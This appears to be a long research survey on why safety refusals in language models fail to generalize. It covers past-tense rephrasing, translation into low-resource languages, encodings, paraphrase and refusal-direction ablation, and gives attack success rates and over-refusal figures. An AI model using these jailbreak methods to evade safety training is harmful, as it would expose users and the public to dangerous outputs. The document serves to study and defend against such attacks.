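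Some of this disagreement probably arises because the rewording changes more than the tense. It turns a request to write something into a question about what people wrote, and a general answer to that question may be much less harmful than the text originally requested.

This was especially clear with o1-mini and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When asked for an article, for example, they often gave general information about how to write one. In the successful jailbreaks, the model typically acknowledged in the summary of its reasoning that the request might be harmful, but often answered anyway because the question was historical.

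People also disagree about such answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether letting the same two models reason for longer made them more robust. Longer reasoning usually helped on tasks with an unambiguous rule. But on requests for help with misuse, attackers could still find wordings for which answering was not clearly a violation, and even human evaluators often struggled to agree on whether an output was harmful.

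### Why the past tense?

The future tense was less effective than the past tense on all ten models, even with the same rewriter and number of attempts. So turning a request into a question and trying 20 times can't explain the whole effect. Tense, or what it implies about the purpose of the question, must matter too.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations. Safety data may contain fewer harmful requests about past events than about future or hypothetical ones, so that a past-tense request is novel relative to that data. Alternatively, models may have learned that questions about history are usually harmless, and so treat them as more benign than questions about the future. The study doesn't test either explanation, and the safety data for most of these models is not public.

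The researchers nevertheless believe the gap exists mainly because past-tense requests were out of distribution relative to the refusal examples. They suggest that changing the tense matters more than changing the language because models represent the same idea similarly across languages but need distinct representations for different tenses. They did not measure those representations.

The attack's success also depended on the subject of the request. For most models it was nearly perfect for malware, fraud, economic harm and government decisions, and consistently lower for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. The researchers think that requests in the second group contain more conspicuous words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal. Another possible reason is that these requests are more often for a particular piece of writing, and rephrasing them as questions about the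 past removes the request for that writing. The attack did sometimes work less well on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event.

### Closing the gap with 394 examples

If the models failed because safety training had not covered the past tense, adding past-tense examples should help. To test this, the researchers picked 50 of the 100 harmful requests at random and produced 394 past-tense versions. They paired each version with the same short refusal and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these pairs, mixed with ordinary conversations to limit over-refusal. Then they attacked the model with past-tense versions of the other 50 requests, again with 20 attempts each. They also measured over-refusal on 100 borderline but harmless requests about similar topics.

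The number of refusal examples stayed at 394 while the number of ordinary conversations varied. The counts below follow from the stated proportions, and the success rates come from GPT-4.

| Share of refusal examples | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
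| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 61% |

After fine-tuning on refusals of some harmful requests in the past tense, the model also refused many of the 50 test requests, none of which it had seen during fine-tuning in any tense. The mixture with 2% refusals is the most informative, because the attack's success rate fell by 50 points while over-refusal rose by only three. With larger shares of refusals, part of the drop may have come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

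This is close to a direct test of functional novelty, but the test requests were only partly new. The random split probably put most of the ten categories in both halves, and the same rewriter produced the training and test questions, so they were probably similar in form. A model could do well by learning to refuse questions that begin "How did people". Asking it harmless questions about history would check for this, but the study reports no such test.

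It also lacks a comparison with 394 extra refusals in the present tense, which might have helped too. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that additional safety training on plain harmful requests alone substantially lowered the success rate of the past-tense attack on a small reasoning model, though it remained high. Some of the benefit therefore transfers without any past-tense examples.

Training a model to refuse past-tense requests doesn't settle which explanation is right. The refusal examples would help whether the model had learned nothing about such requests or had learned to treat history as harmless.

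The rise in over-refusal probably comes from the harmless wording in harmful training requests, which a model can learn to associate with refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, showed this by removing the harmful part of each training request. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 4% of the harmless remainders. After fine-tuning on a mixture of refusals and ordinary conversations, it refused 71%. When the researchers reworded the remainders to be less like the training requests, the figure fell to 45%.

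In one experiment, replacing about 22,000 generic harmless examples with 248 that resembled the harmful ones reduced refusals on a difficult over-refusal test from nearly 100% to 59%, but raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from 1% to 8%. By the same logic, a better fix for the weakness to past-tense requests would include harmless questions about the past.

### Tense and paraphrase on newer models

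The gap was still there in late 2025. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, wrote 60 harmful requests set in Nigeria, on topics such as local fraud schemes and tampering with electricity meters, and put each into several tenses. They tested three leading models in English and in Hausa, a West African language. The table shows the share of unsafe answers in English.

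| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 83% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | 92% | 58% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60% | 85% | 43% |

These rates aren't comparable with those from 2024. Models answered many of the direct requests, which suggests that the requests were milder or less familiar than JailbreakBench's, and some were about things like cheating in exams. Each rate is also based on only 60 prompts. Still, the past tense raised the share of unsafe responses for every model, by 45 percentage points for GPT-5.1.

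In 2024, putting a request in the future tense made every model less safe than asking directly did, but here it made two of the three models safer and left GPT-5.1 about the same. This is evidence against the idea that any departure from the usual wording weakens refusal. The result fits the idea that models treat questions about the past as harmless and speculative ones as suspect. Another possible explanation is that developers have since added more hypothetical requests to their safety data. No one seems to have published a similar test of tense on models released in 2026.

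Other small rewordings have a much weaker average effect. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 370 harmful requests in their standard wording and in four other forms. One form, a paraphrase made by translating the request into another language and back, raised GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers only from 5.4% to 7.0%, whereas the past tense had raised the same model's rate from 1% to 57% on a single attempt. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the difference is large enough to suggest that new wording alone does not explain why the past tense defeats refusal.

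However, the averages hide changes in how models handle individual requests. Between 5% and 13% of the requests that a model handled safely in standard wording got an unsafe answer in at least one other form. Random variation does not explain this, because no safe answer became unsafe when the team asked two of the models the original questions five times at the lowest randomness setting. Rewording also made models refuse 6–18% of a set of harmless requests that they had answered in the original wording. No form was consistently the most dangerous, so it would be hard to predict from the form alone which requests would get unsafe answers.

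Models are even less consistent on borderline requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) reports results for such requests on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each set contained five paraphrases of the same request, and 25% of the sets received a mixture of safe and unsafe answers.

### Does refusal depend on alarming words?

Putting requests in the past tense worked less well for harassment and sexual content, which suggests that conspicuous words help trigger refusals. If so, a model could answer a harmful request that lacks such words even if its safety training had covered the subject thoroughly.

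*Intent Laundering* reports the largest effect of this kind. A language model rewrote harmful requests to remove alarming language while keeping their intent. Across ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, the average success rate rose from 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from 11% to 79% on HarmBench. But the rewrites also moved many requests into fictional settings, so the increase can't be attributed to vocabulary alone.

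Changing a single word has a much smaller effect. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) studied eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They replaced the most alarming word in a harmful request with a milder synonym, which was possible for 64% of the requests. Refusals fell by 8 to 23 percentage points, but the measured harmfulness of the answers rose by at most 0.04, so a model that stops refusing doesn't necessarily give a harmful answer.

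The same study found that alarming words can cause refusals even when they are unrelated to the request. Adding one such word to the end of prompts that all eight models had answered raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points. One model often refused even in cases where it could identify the added word as out of place when asked separately.

These models respond to more than vocabulary. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compares four groups of 120 prompts, harmful and harmless, each with and without alarming words. In a statistical model of the results, harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 170 ($e^{5.12}$) and alarming wording by about 9 ($e^{2.20}$). The harmless prompts with alarming words came from a set written to sound harmful, so they may differ from the others in more than vocabulary.

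Sentence structure can matter as well. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) took a sentence pattern that was common in a model's training data for an unrelated, harmless task and added it to requests that the model often refused. In one test, refusals fell from 40% to 2.5%. The pattern probably worked because, in training, it had appeared with tasks that the model was supposed to carry out.

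## Harmful requests in other languages and encodings

Translation changes nearly all the words in a prompt but keeps its meaning. The Italian for "Who wrote the Harry Potter books?" is "Chi ha scritto i libri di Harry Potter?", which shares only the name with the English. If unfamiliar wording were enough to defeat safety training, a model that learned to refuse mainly from English examples would fail about equally often in every other language.

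Failure rates vary widely between languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say that preference training tends to carry over to other languages, though it did not carry over to the past tense. But the experiments they cite measured toxicity rather than refusal.

### English training and toxic text in 17 languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six multilingual models by direct preference optimization on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation and a preferred non-toxic one. They then gave the models about 1,000 provocative prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations of each.

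For the smallest model, mGPT, the probability that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over the languages. For the other five models it fell from 46–64% to 6–23%. The larger models improved less, probably because the team updated less than 2% of those models' parameters.

Li and colleagues traced the effect to 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons. These neurons responded to toxic prompts in many languages, and some promoted words with related meanings in several languages. Suppressing the 36 neurons by hand lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training had weakened the same neurons, which explains how it could affect other languages.

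The benefit was greatest in languages that mGPT represents similarly to English. To measure this similarity, the team took 200 toxic prompts in each language and checked how often the English sentence with the closest internal representation was the correct translation. The correlation between this accuracy and the percentage drop in toxicity was 0.73. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, and mGPT was trained on less text in these languages than in the other 13. The study could not include languages with very little text, because its toxicity classifier did not support them.

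Reducing toxicity may also be easier than refusing harmful requests. A model can produce less toxic text by avoiding certain words, but it has to recognise what a request is for in order to refuse it.

### Refusal in low-resource languages

Refusal transferred much less evenly. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into 12 languages and gave them to GPT-4. They translated the responses back into English and sorted them by hand. The table shows some of the results in percent. Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani are *low-resource* languages, which means little digital text exists in them.

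| Form of the request | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Italian | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Base64 | 0.2 | 99.6 | 0.2 |

GPT-4 refused requests in Italian as reliably as in English, although the wording was almost entirely different. In Zulu it refused only 17% of them. It gave fewer harmful answers in Hmong than in Zulu, but mainly because two thirds of its Hmong responses were unclear. Of the clear ones, 86% were harmful.

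The study's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages. The figure would have been only slightly higher, 84%, if the results in the four languages had been independent, so a request that GPT-4 refused in one of them often succeeded in another.

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in GPT-4 with a different set of languages. Among relevant responses, 0–2% were harmful in nine high-resource languages and 25–38% in nine low-resource ones.

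### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The gap persists in newer studies, though most of them test small open models released in 2024. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three such models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with a share above 1%, 78.9% in those between 0.1% and 1%, and 43.9% in those below 0.1%.

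Models can differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests in the same language. In Swahili, Gemma 2 9B refused 86.2% of the harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B 38.6% and Qwen2.5 7B 22.9%. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of the harmful requests but also 39.8% of the harmless ones, so its refusals barely depended on whether a request was harmful.

The exact rates depend heavily on the judge. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, built the dataset that Aziz and colleagues later extended. They report that Gemma complied with 56.6% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, whereas Aziz and colleagues report that it refused 66.6%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot both be right for the same responses. Wang and colleagues translated the responses into English before judging them, and the judge that Aziz and colleagues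 used tended to label responses as refusals when people did not.

There is less evidence on larger commercial models. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English and between 35% and 55% in four West African languages, but the test had only 14 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), in which people checked the judge's labels, found that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than those in English. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area. No one seems to have published a broad test of low-resource languages on the leading models of late 2026.

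A change of language can also make a model too cautious. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares two small open models in English and 11 other languages. One refused 94% of harmful requests in English but only 74% in Turkish. The other refused harmful requests about as often in every language, but it refused 6.4% of harmless requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

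### Would translated safety data close the gap?

If models fail in Hausa because their safety data is mostly in English, adding safety data in Hausa should help. Shen and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B. They translated a public set of safety examples into several languages, balanced the amount in each language, and trained the model on the mixture. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, again excluding irrelevant ones.

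| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Fine-tuning on translated examples | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 |

Before safety training, the model was about equally unsafe in high-resource and low-resource languages. Fine-tuning lowered the rate of unsafe responses by 20 percentage points in high-resource languages but only 10 in low-resource ones, even though the training data was balanced. Reinforcement learning then undid part of the improvement. The reward model that guided it picked the better of two answers 49.4% of the time in low-resource languages, which is no better than chance.

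Covering a language in safety training was therefore not enough, and Shen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is pretraining. This is plausible, because a model that barely understands a language can't learn much from safety examples in it. But machine translation is also worse for low-resource languages, so the safety examples in those languages may have been poorer. The rates are also noisy, since the fine-tuned model gave relevant responses only 28% of the time in low-resource languages and 38% in high-resource ones.

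A more direct test gave weak support. The team applied the same fine-tuning to a version of Llama 2 with additional pretraining on multilingual text. Its rate of harmful answers was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them did not shrink.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and reports that several identify pretraining coverage as the main obstacle. The overall pattern fits this explanation, with exceptions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 complied with 25.0% of harmful requests in Japanese and 10.0% in Thai, although Japanese makes up more of Common Crawl. Llama 3.1's safety training may have covered Thai better, but the data is not public.

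### A shared representation of refusal

Some of the strongest evidence on why refusal transfers at all comes from inside the models. Let $h(x)$ be the list of numbers, or *activations*, with which a model represents a prompt $x$ at a particular layer. Wang and colleagues took sets of harmful prompts $H$ and harmless prompts $N$ in one language and subtracted the average activations:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x).$$

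The result is a *refusal direction*. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by changing the activations as the model runs. With $\hat r$ for $r$ scaled to length 1, they can remove the direction or add some multiple $\alpha$ of it:

$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot h) \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + \alpha \hat r.$$

Removing a direction computed from English prompts made models comply with many more harmful requests in all 14 languages. When the direction came from German, Chinese or Thai prompts, compliance typically approached or exceeded 90% in the other languages. Adding the English direction reduced compliance. In Gemma, it fell to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

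These models therefore use largely the same internal direction to refuse in different languages, which explains how English safety training can protect users who write in Italian. But that direction also influences refusal in Yoruba, so it doesn't explain why the protection fails there.

Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English, but their measurements fit this only partly. On a scale where higher values mean better separation, Llama 3.1 scored 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. Yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

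Aziz and colleagues propose instead that the model detects the harm but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. They computed a similar direction $v$ from ten high-resource languages and gave each prompt the score $s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$. The score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, including many where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource ones.

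Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model refuses any prompt that scores above 5. In English, two harmful prompts score 8 and 7, and two harmless ones score 2 and 1. In Yoruba, the harmful prompts score 4 and 3, and the harmless ones score 1 and 0. The AUC is 1 in both languages, but the model refuses neither harmful prompt in Yoruba.

If this account is right, lowering the threshold should restore many refusals. The team trained a small classifier on activations from high-resource languages and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The method added the direction when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful and removed it otherwise, leaving the models' weights unchanged. Across six low-resource languages, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%.

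A weak signal can't be the whole explanation, though. In about two thirds of Qwen's remaining failures, the classifier had labelled the prompt harmful and the method had added the direction, but the model still did not refuse.

It is also somewhat unclear how well the models recognise harm. The harmless prompts in this dataset are ordinary instructions on unrelated subjects, so a classifier could partly succeed by telling topics apart. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) made a stricter comparison by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same structure. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations, on prompts in 18 languages.

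The probes could still identify harmful prompts in languages such as Turkish and Hindi with an AUC of at least 0.85, but in Yoruba and Zulu they performed close to chance in the later layers of all three models. The explanation may therefore depend on how much pretraining text the model saw in each language. With a moderate amount, it may recognise harm without refusing, but with very little, it may not represent the harm clearly enough to act on it.

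### Unusual scripts and encoded text

A change of script can matter as much as a change of language. Ifebi and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 failed to refuse about 15% of harmful requests in ordinary Hindi but 99% of the same requests in Latin letters. Many people type Hindi this way. French requests in a partly Cyrillic spelling, which almost nobody uses, had a reported success rate of 0%.

These figures should be read with caution because the study counted every response that was not a refusal as a success, even if the model had misunderstood the request. The result for Yoruba is also odd, because the language already uses the Latin alphabet. Converting it to Latin letters should have changed little, but the success rate on Qwen fell from 75% to 0%.

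Encoded text is the clearest case of mismatched generalization, because a model must be able to decode a request before it can give a harmful answer. But encoding a request does not always get it past safety training. In tests by Yong and colleagues, GPT-4 refused 99.6% of the requests in Base64. They suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against this attack.

Newer models lose less of their ability when they work with encoded text. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to multiple-choice science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Much of the difference arose because stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. Safety training therefore has to cover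 more encodings as models improve.

### What a surface-novelty score would capture

Nearly every translation scores close to the maximum for surface novelty relative to English safety examples. The score therefore cannot distinguish Italian, in which GPT-4 refused 99% of harmful requests, from Zulu, in which it refused 17%.

The score would be more useful if it were computed relative to the pretraining text. A corpus with little Zulu contains few Zulu n-grams, so requests in Zulu would look more novel than requests in Italian. The score would roughly measure how much pretraining data exists in a language, and it would predict many of the failures. But it would also flag harmless requests in the same languages and rank Base64 among the most novel inputs, even though GPT-4 almost always refused requests encoded that way.

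Mixed-language prompts are another problem for the score. Ifebi and colleagues tested prompts written partly in English and partly in a low-resource language. On one model, Aya Expanse 8B, these prompts succeeded 62% of the time with Yoruba and Zulu and 42% with Guarani, compared with an average of about 35% for full translations into low-resource languages. The mixed prompts shared more wording with English text, so they would have scored as more familiar than the full translations, yet they worked more often.

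Someone with access to the safety data could also use a surface-novelty score to check whether the data covers a language, but the score could not show whether the model learned from that data. After Shen and colleagues added translated safety examples, requests in Hausa would have looked far less novel compared with the safety data, yet answers in low-resource languages became only slightly safer.

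The score can't detect shared representations, because two sentences with no words in common can still produce similar activations. Detecting them requires comparing representations instead of words, as Li and colleagues did when they matched prompts to their English translations inside mGPT.

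## Refusal and distance from known prompts in embedding space

If safety training works mainly on prompts close in meaning to the training prompts, a model should refuse less reliably as prompts get farther from those in embedding space. This version of the OOD explanation avoids the main weakness of the version based on surface novelty, because an encoder can place a translation or paraphrase close to the original. Some researchers have tested this explanation with questions at various distances from requests that models refuse. Others have fine-tuned models on a few known prompts and measured how far refusal spread to other prompts.

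### Natural questions related to a refused request

Addepalli and colleagues asked whether models that refuse a harmful request also refuse ordinary questions related to it. For a request $x$, they considered the set

$$T_{x,\varepsilon} = \{x' \in D_{nat} : 1 - \cos(\text{Enc}(x'), \text{Enc}(x)) < \varepsilon\},$$

where $D_{nat}$ is natural text of the kind found in pretraining data and $\varepsilon$ is a radius. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a question belongs to the set if its cosine similarity to the request is above 0.7.

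The team started from the 100 requests in JailbreakBench and tried about 1,000 questions for each. Language models generated the questions from material related to the request, with no instruction to get around refusals and no feedback from the model under test. The team asked each question four times and counted it as a success if a judge found at least three of the four answers unsafe. At least one question succeeded for 82% of the requests on GPT-4 and 93% on GPT-3.5. When the team used about 1,000 plain paraphrases of each request instead, the rates were 41% on GPT-4 and 66% on GPT-3.5.

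These figures look more alarming than the typical answer was because there were so many questions. In a second test, with one answer per question and no randomness, at least one question succeeded on GPT-4o for 89% of the requests, at least 10 for 68%, and at least 100 for 8%. On average, only about 36 of the 1,000 questions succeeded. The 89% is also sensitive to judging errors. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe answers would produce at least one false success for 99% of requests, so the figures for at least 10 and at least 100 successes are more reliable.

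The related questions were on average further from the original requests than the paraphrases were. The table shows the approximate percentage of prompts that succeeded in the second test.

| Model | Original request | Paraphrases | Related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29 | 26.4 | 12.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11 | 18.2 | 7.1 |
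| Mistral 7B | 35 | 35.7 | 9.5 |

The first three models gave slightly more unsafe answers at greater distances, and the other three gave far fewer. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that developers had probably trained the first three on the JailbreakBench requests but had not trained the others on all of them. If so, distance from a request is a proxy for distance from the safety data only when that data contains the request. The related questions were probably also less directly harmful, so even a model with no safety training might give fewer harmful answers to them.

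The rise in the first three models is small. For GPT-4o and Gemma 2 it is less than two standard errors, assuming the two sets of questions are independent. But the related questions succeeded for more requests than the paraphrases did. On GPT-4o, at least 10 related questions succeeded for 68% of requests, compared with 38% for paraphrases.

The study also reports that, for GPT-3.5, the success rate fell as the minimum similarity rose, but was still close to 80% at 0.7. This fall could occur even if refusal didn't weaken with distance, because the rate evidently counts requests with at least one successful question, and a higher minimum leaves fewer questions to try. If 3% of questions succeeded at every distance, a request with 100 qualifying questions would have a 95% chance of at least one success, and a request with 10 would have a 26% chance. The share of individual questions that succeed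 in each band of similarity would be a better measure.

### Why perplexity filters miss these questions

A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, and these questions are short and fluent. Addepalli and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B to find the least probable five-word stretch in each prompt, then compared the average log-likelihood of these stretches across several attacks. A log-likelihood closer to zero means the text is more probable.

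| Prompt | Log-likelihood of the least probable stretch | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | −48 | 86 |
| Related question | −55 | 101 |
| Fictional scenario refined by a language model | −58 | 502 |
| Request with an optimized string of odd characters | −145 | 193 |
| Long template with a string found by random search | −368 | 2,182 |

A perplexity filter strict enough to catch most of the related questions would probably also block many plainly worded harmless questions. The fictional scenarios are nearly as probable to the model as the related questions, even though few users would write anything like them. Perplexity measures how predictable the words are, and a contrived situation can be described in predictable words.

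Defences that rely on jailbreaks being fragile fail for a similar reason. Replacing words with synonyms before passing prompts to GPT-3.5 reduced the success rate of the random-search attack from 93% to 5%, but reduced that of the related questions only from 95% to 84%.

### Fine-tuning on 47 jailbreaks

Fine-tuning gives researchers a reference set that they know exactly. Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*, start from a simple model of what such training does. If a developer fine-tunes on a set of prompts $D$, the model refuses everything in

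$$V_\varepsilon(D) = \bigcup_{s \in D} B(s, \varepsilon),$$

where $B(s, \varepsilon)$ contains all prompts within distance $\varepsilon$ of $s$. This is the OOD explanation in its purest form, since distance alone decides whether a prompt is safe.

The paper's simplest example places prompts on a circle of circumference 1. An evaluator sends attacks at 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5, one per round. After each round, the developer trains on the attack and may add copies of earlier prompts, shifted by 1/3 or 2/3. A copy shifted once never lands closer than 1/15 to any of the five attacks. If $\varepsilon$, the distance over which training generalizes, is below 1/15, the copies block none of the attacks, and all five succeed the first time. If $\varepsilon$ is slightly above 1/15, a copy can block an attack the developer has not yet seen. A small difference in how far training generalizes can therefore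 determine whether adding copies helps.

*On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (Wang, 2026), a set of slides from May 2026, describes an experiment that tests for this kind of locality. Wang picked 47 prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset of more than 80,000 examples, choosing ones with many close neighbours, and fine-tuned three open models on them (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters). Wang then tested the models on 2,999 other prompts at varied distances from the 47, measuring distance with each model's own embeddings, reduced to fewer dimensions. A version of Olmo 3 judged the answers.

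*The Evaluation Game* reports that, in all three model families, refusal rates on test prompts were highly correlated with distance from the fine-tuning prompts. It concludes that such fine-tuning "induces only local generalization". This is the most direct support for the distance explanation so far. But a correlation doesn't show how steeply refusal rates fall. A steady drop from 95% to 85% can have the same correlation with distance as a steady drop from 95% to 5%.

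Fine-tuning can also affect behaviour on inputs far from the training examples. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, discusses cases in which training on a few examples changed a model's behaviour on unrelated inputs. One such case is *emergent misalignment*, where narrow training makes a model behave badly in general. Any limit on how far refusals spread must therefore depend on the particular training as well as the geometry of the embedding space.

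### How far refusals spread to harmless prompts

To study a related question, Xue and colleagues removed the harmful part of harmful training requests and reworded what was left at three levels, each less similar to the original than the last. The table shows refusal rates in percent for two models fine-tuned with slightly different methods.

| Model and training | Harmless remainder | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
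|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without safety training | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| + refusals only | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 96.4 |
| + refusals and ordinary examples | 71.4 | 70.6 | 64.3 | 45.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 22.2 | 16.6 | 14.9 | 3.2 |
| + refusals only | 94.7 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 61.9 |
| + refusals and ordinary examples | 66.9 | 66.1 | 62.3 | 31.7 |

Refusal rates fell with distance from known prompts, but the size of the drop depended on the training mixture. When Llama 3 was trained only on refusals, it refused almost everything at every distance. When the mixture included ordinary examples, refusal fell much more steeply. So there is no single distance within which refusal generalizes, because a model learns where to stop refusing from the ordinary examples in its training.

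Before the new fine-tuning, Llama 2 already refused 22.2% of the remainders and only 3.2% of the level 3 versions. Without this baseline, a reader would attribute the whole slope to the new examples. The level 3 versions also omit details, such as the object involved, so they differ in content as well as wording.

Closeness to harmful prompts also causes over-refusal. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compared internal representations layer by layer and found that harmless requests that models tend to refuse lie closer to harmful requests than ordinary requests do. A model that refused everything within some radius of its safety examples would refuse many of these harmless requests.

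Refusal also does not change smoothly over short distances. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built about 10,000 borderline but harmless prompts in groups of paraphrases, and found that models often accept one wording and refuse a close neighbour. They required a cosine similarity of only 0.60 between a paraphrase and its original, so some of the pairs may differ in meaning.

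A more direct way to measure closeness is to ask how much training on one prompt changes the model's output on another. For a small training step on $x$, the change in the model's raw output scores $z$ on another prompt $x'$ is approximately

$$\Delta z(x') \approx -\eta\, K(x', x)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial z(x)}, \qquad K(x', x) = \frac{\partial z(x')}{\partial \theta}\left(\frac{\partial z(x)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top},$$

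where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ for the training loss and $\eta$ for the step size. If $K(x', x)$ is zero, the step leaves the output on $x'$ unchanged, however close the two embeddings are. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked the size of such a kernel throughout safety training. It was particularly large between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful, which explains how refusal spreads from one to the other. The kernel comes closer to functional novelty than an embedding distance does, although it describes only one step at a time and requires access to the weights.

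### Novelty inside the model

*At the Edge of Understanding* measures novelty from a model's activations, without computing a distance to any particular prompt. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to describe the activations with a small number of "concepts" from a large dictionary. If an input needs unusually many concepts, or the autoencoder reconstructs its activations badly, the input counts as unusual. The paper combines the two signs in one score:

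$$F(h) = \frac{\|h - \hat h\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ its reconstruction, $s$ the typical reconstruction error, $z_i$ the strength of concept $i$, and $p_i$ the share of training examples where it is active. A concept active on half the examples adds nothing to the score, and one active on 1% adds about 4.6 times its strength.

The study counted the concepts that 9,938 WildJailbreak prompts activated in Llama 3.1 8B. It selected the 100 concepts most correlated with jailbreak success and found that successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 of them on average, compared with 5.3 for unsuccessful ones. This comparison is partly circular, because concepts selected for their correlation with success will appear more often in successful jailbreaks. Successful jailbreaks also activated more concepts in total, and that count doesn't depend on the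 selection.

However, the autoencoder learned its concepts from a large collection of chatbot conversations, so it measures how unusual something is relative to ordinary chats, not to Llama's safety data.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama so that previously successful jailbreaks produced concept activations like those of refused ones. On 1,988 held-out prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, while over-refusal stayed at about 3%. This suggests that the activations influence refusal, but not that they do so because of novelty, because the training would work equally well if the concepts represented something else, such as a harmless-looking purpose.

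### What else changes with distance

All these results depend on how the researchers measured distance. Addepalli and colleagues used a separate embedding model, Xue and colleagues averaged similarities over Llama 2's layers from the 15th onward, and Wang used each model's own embeddings. Different measures can be almost uncorrelated. On a set of stories with typos, the score from *At the Edge of Understanding* had a correlation of less than 0.09 in absolute value with two standard measures of novelty.

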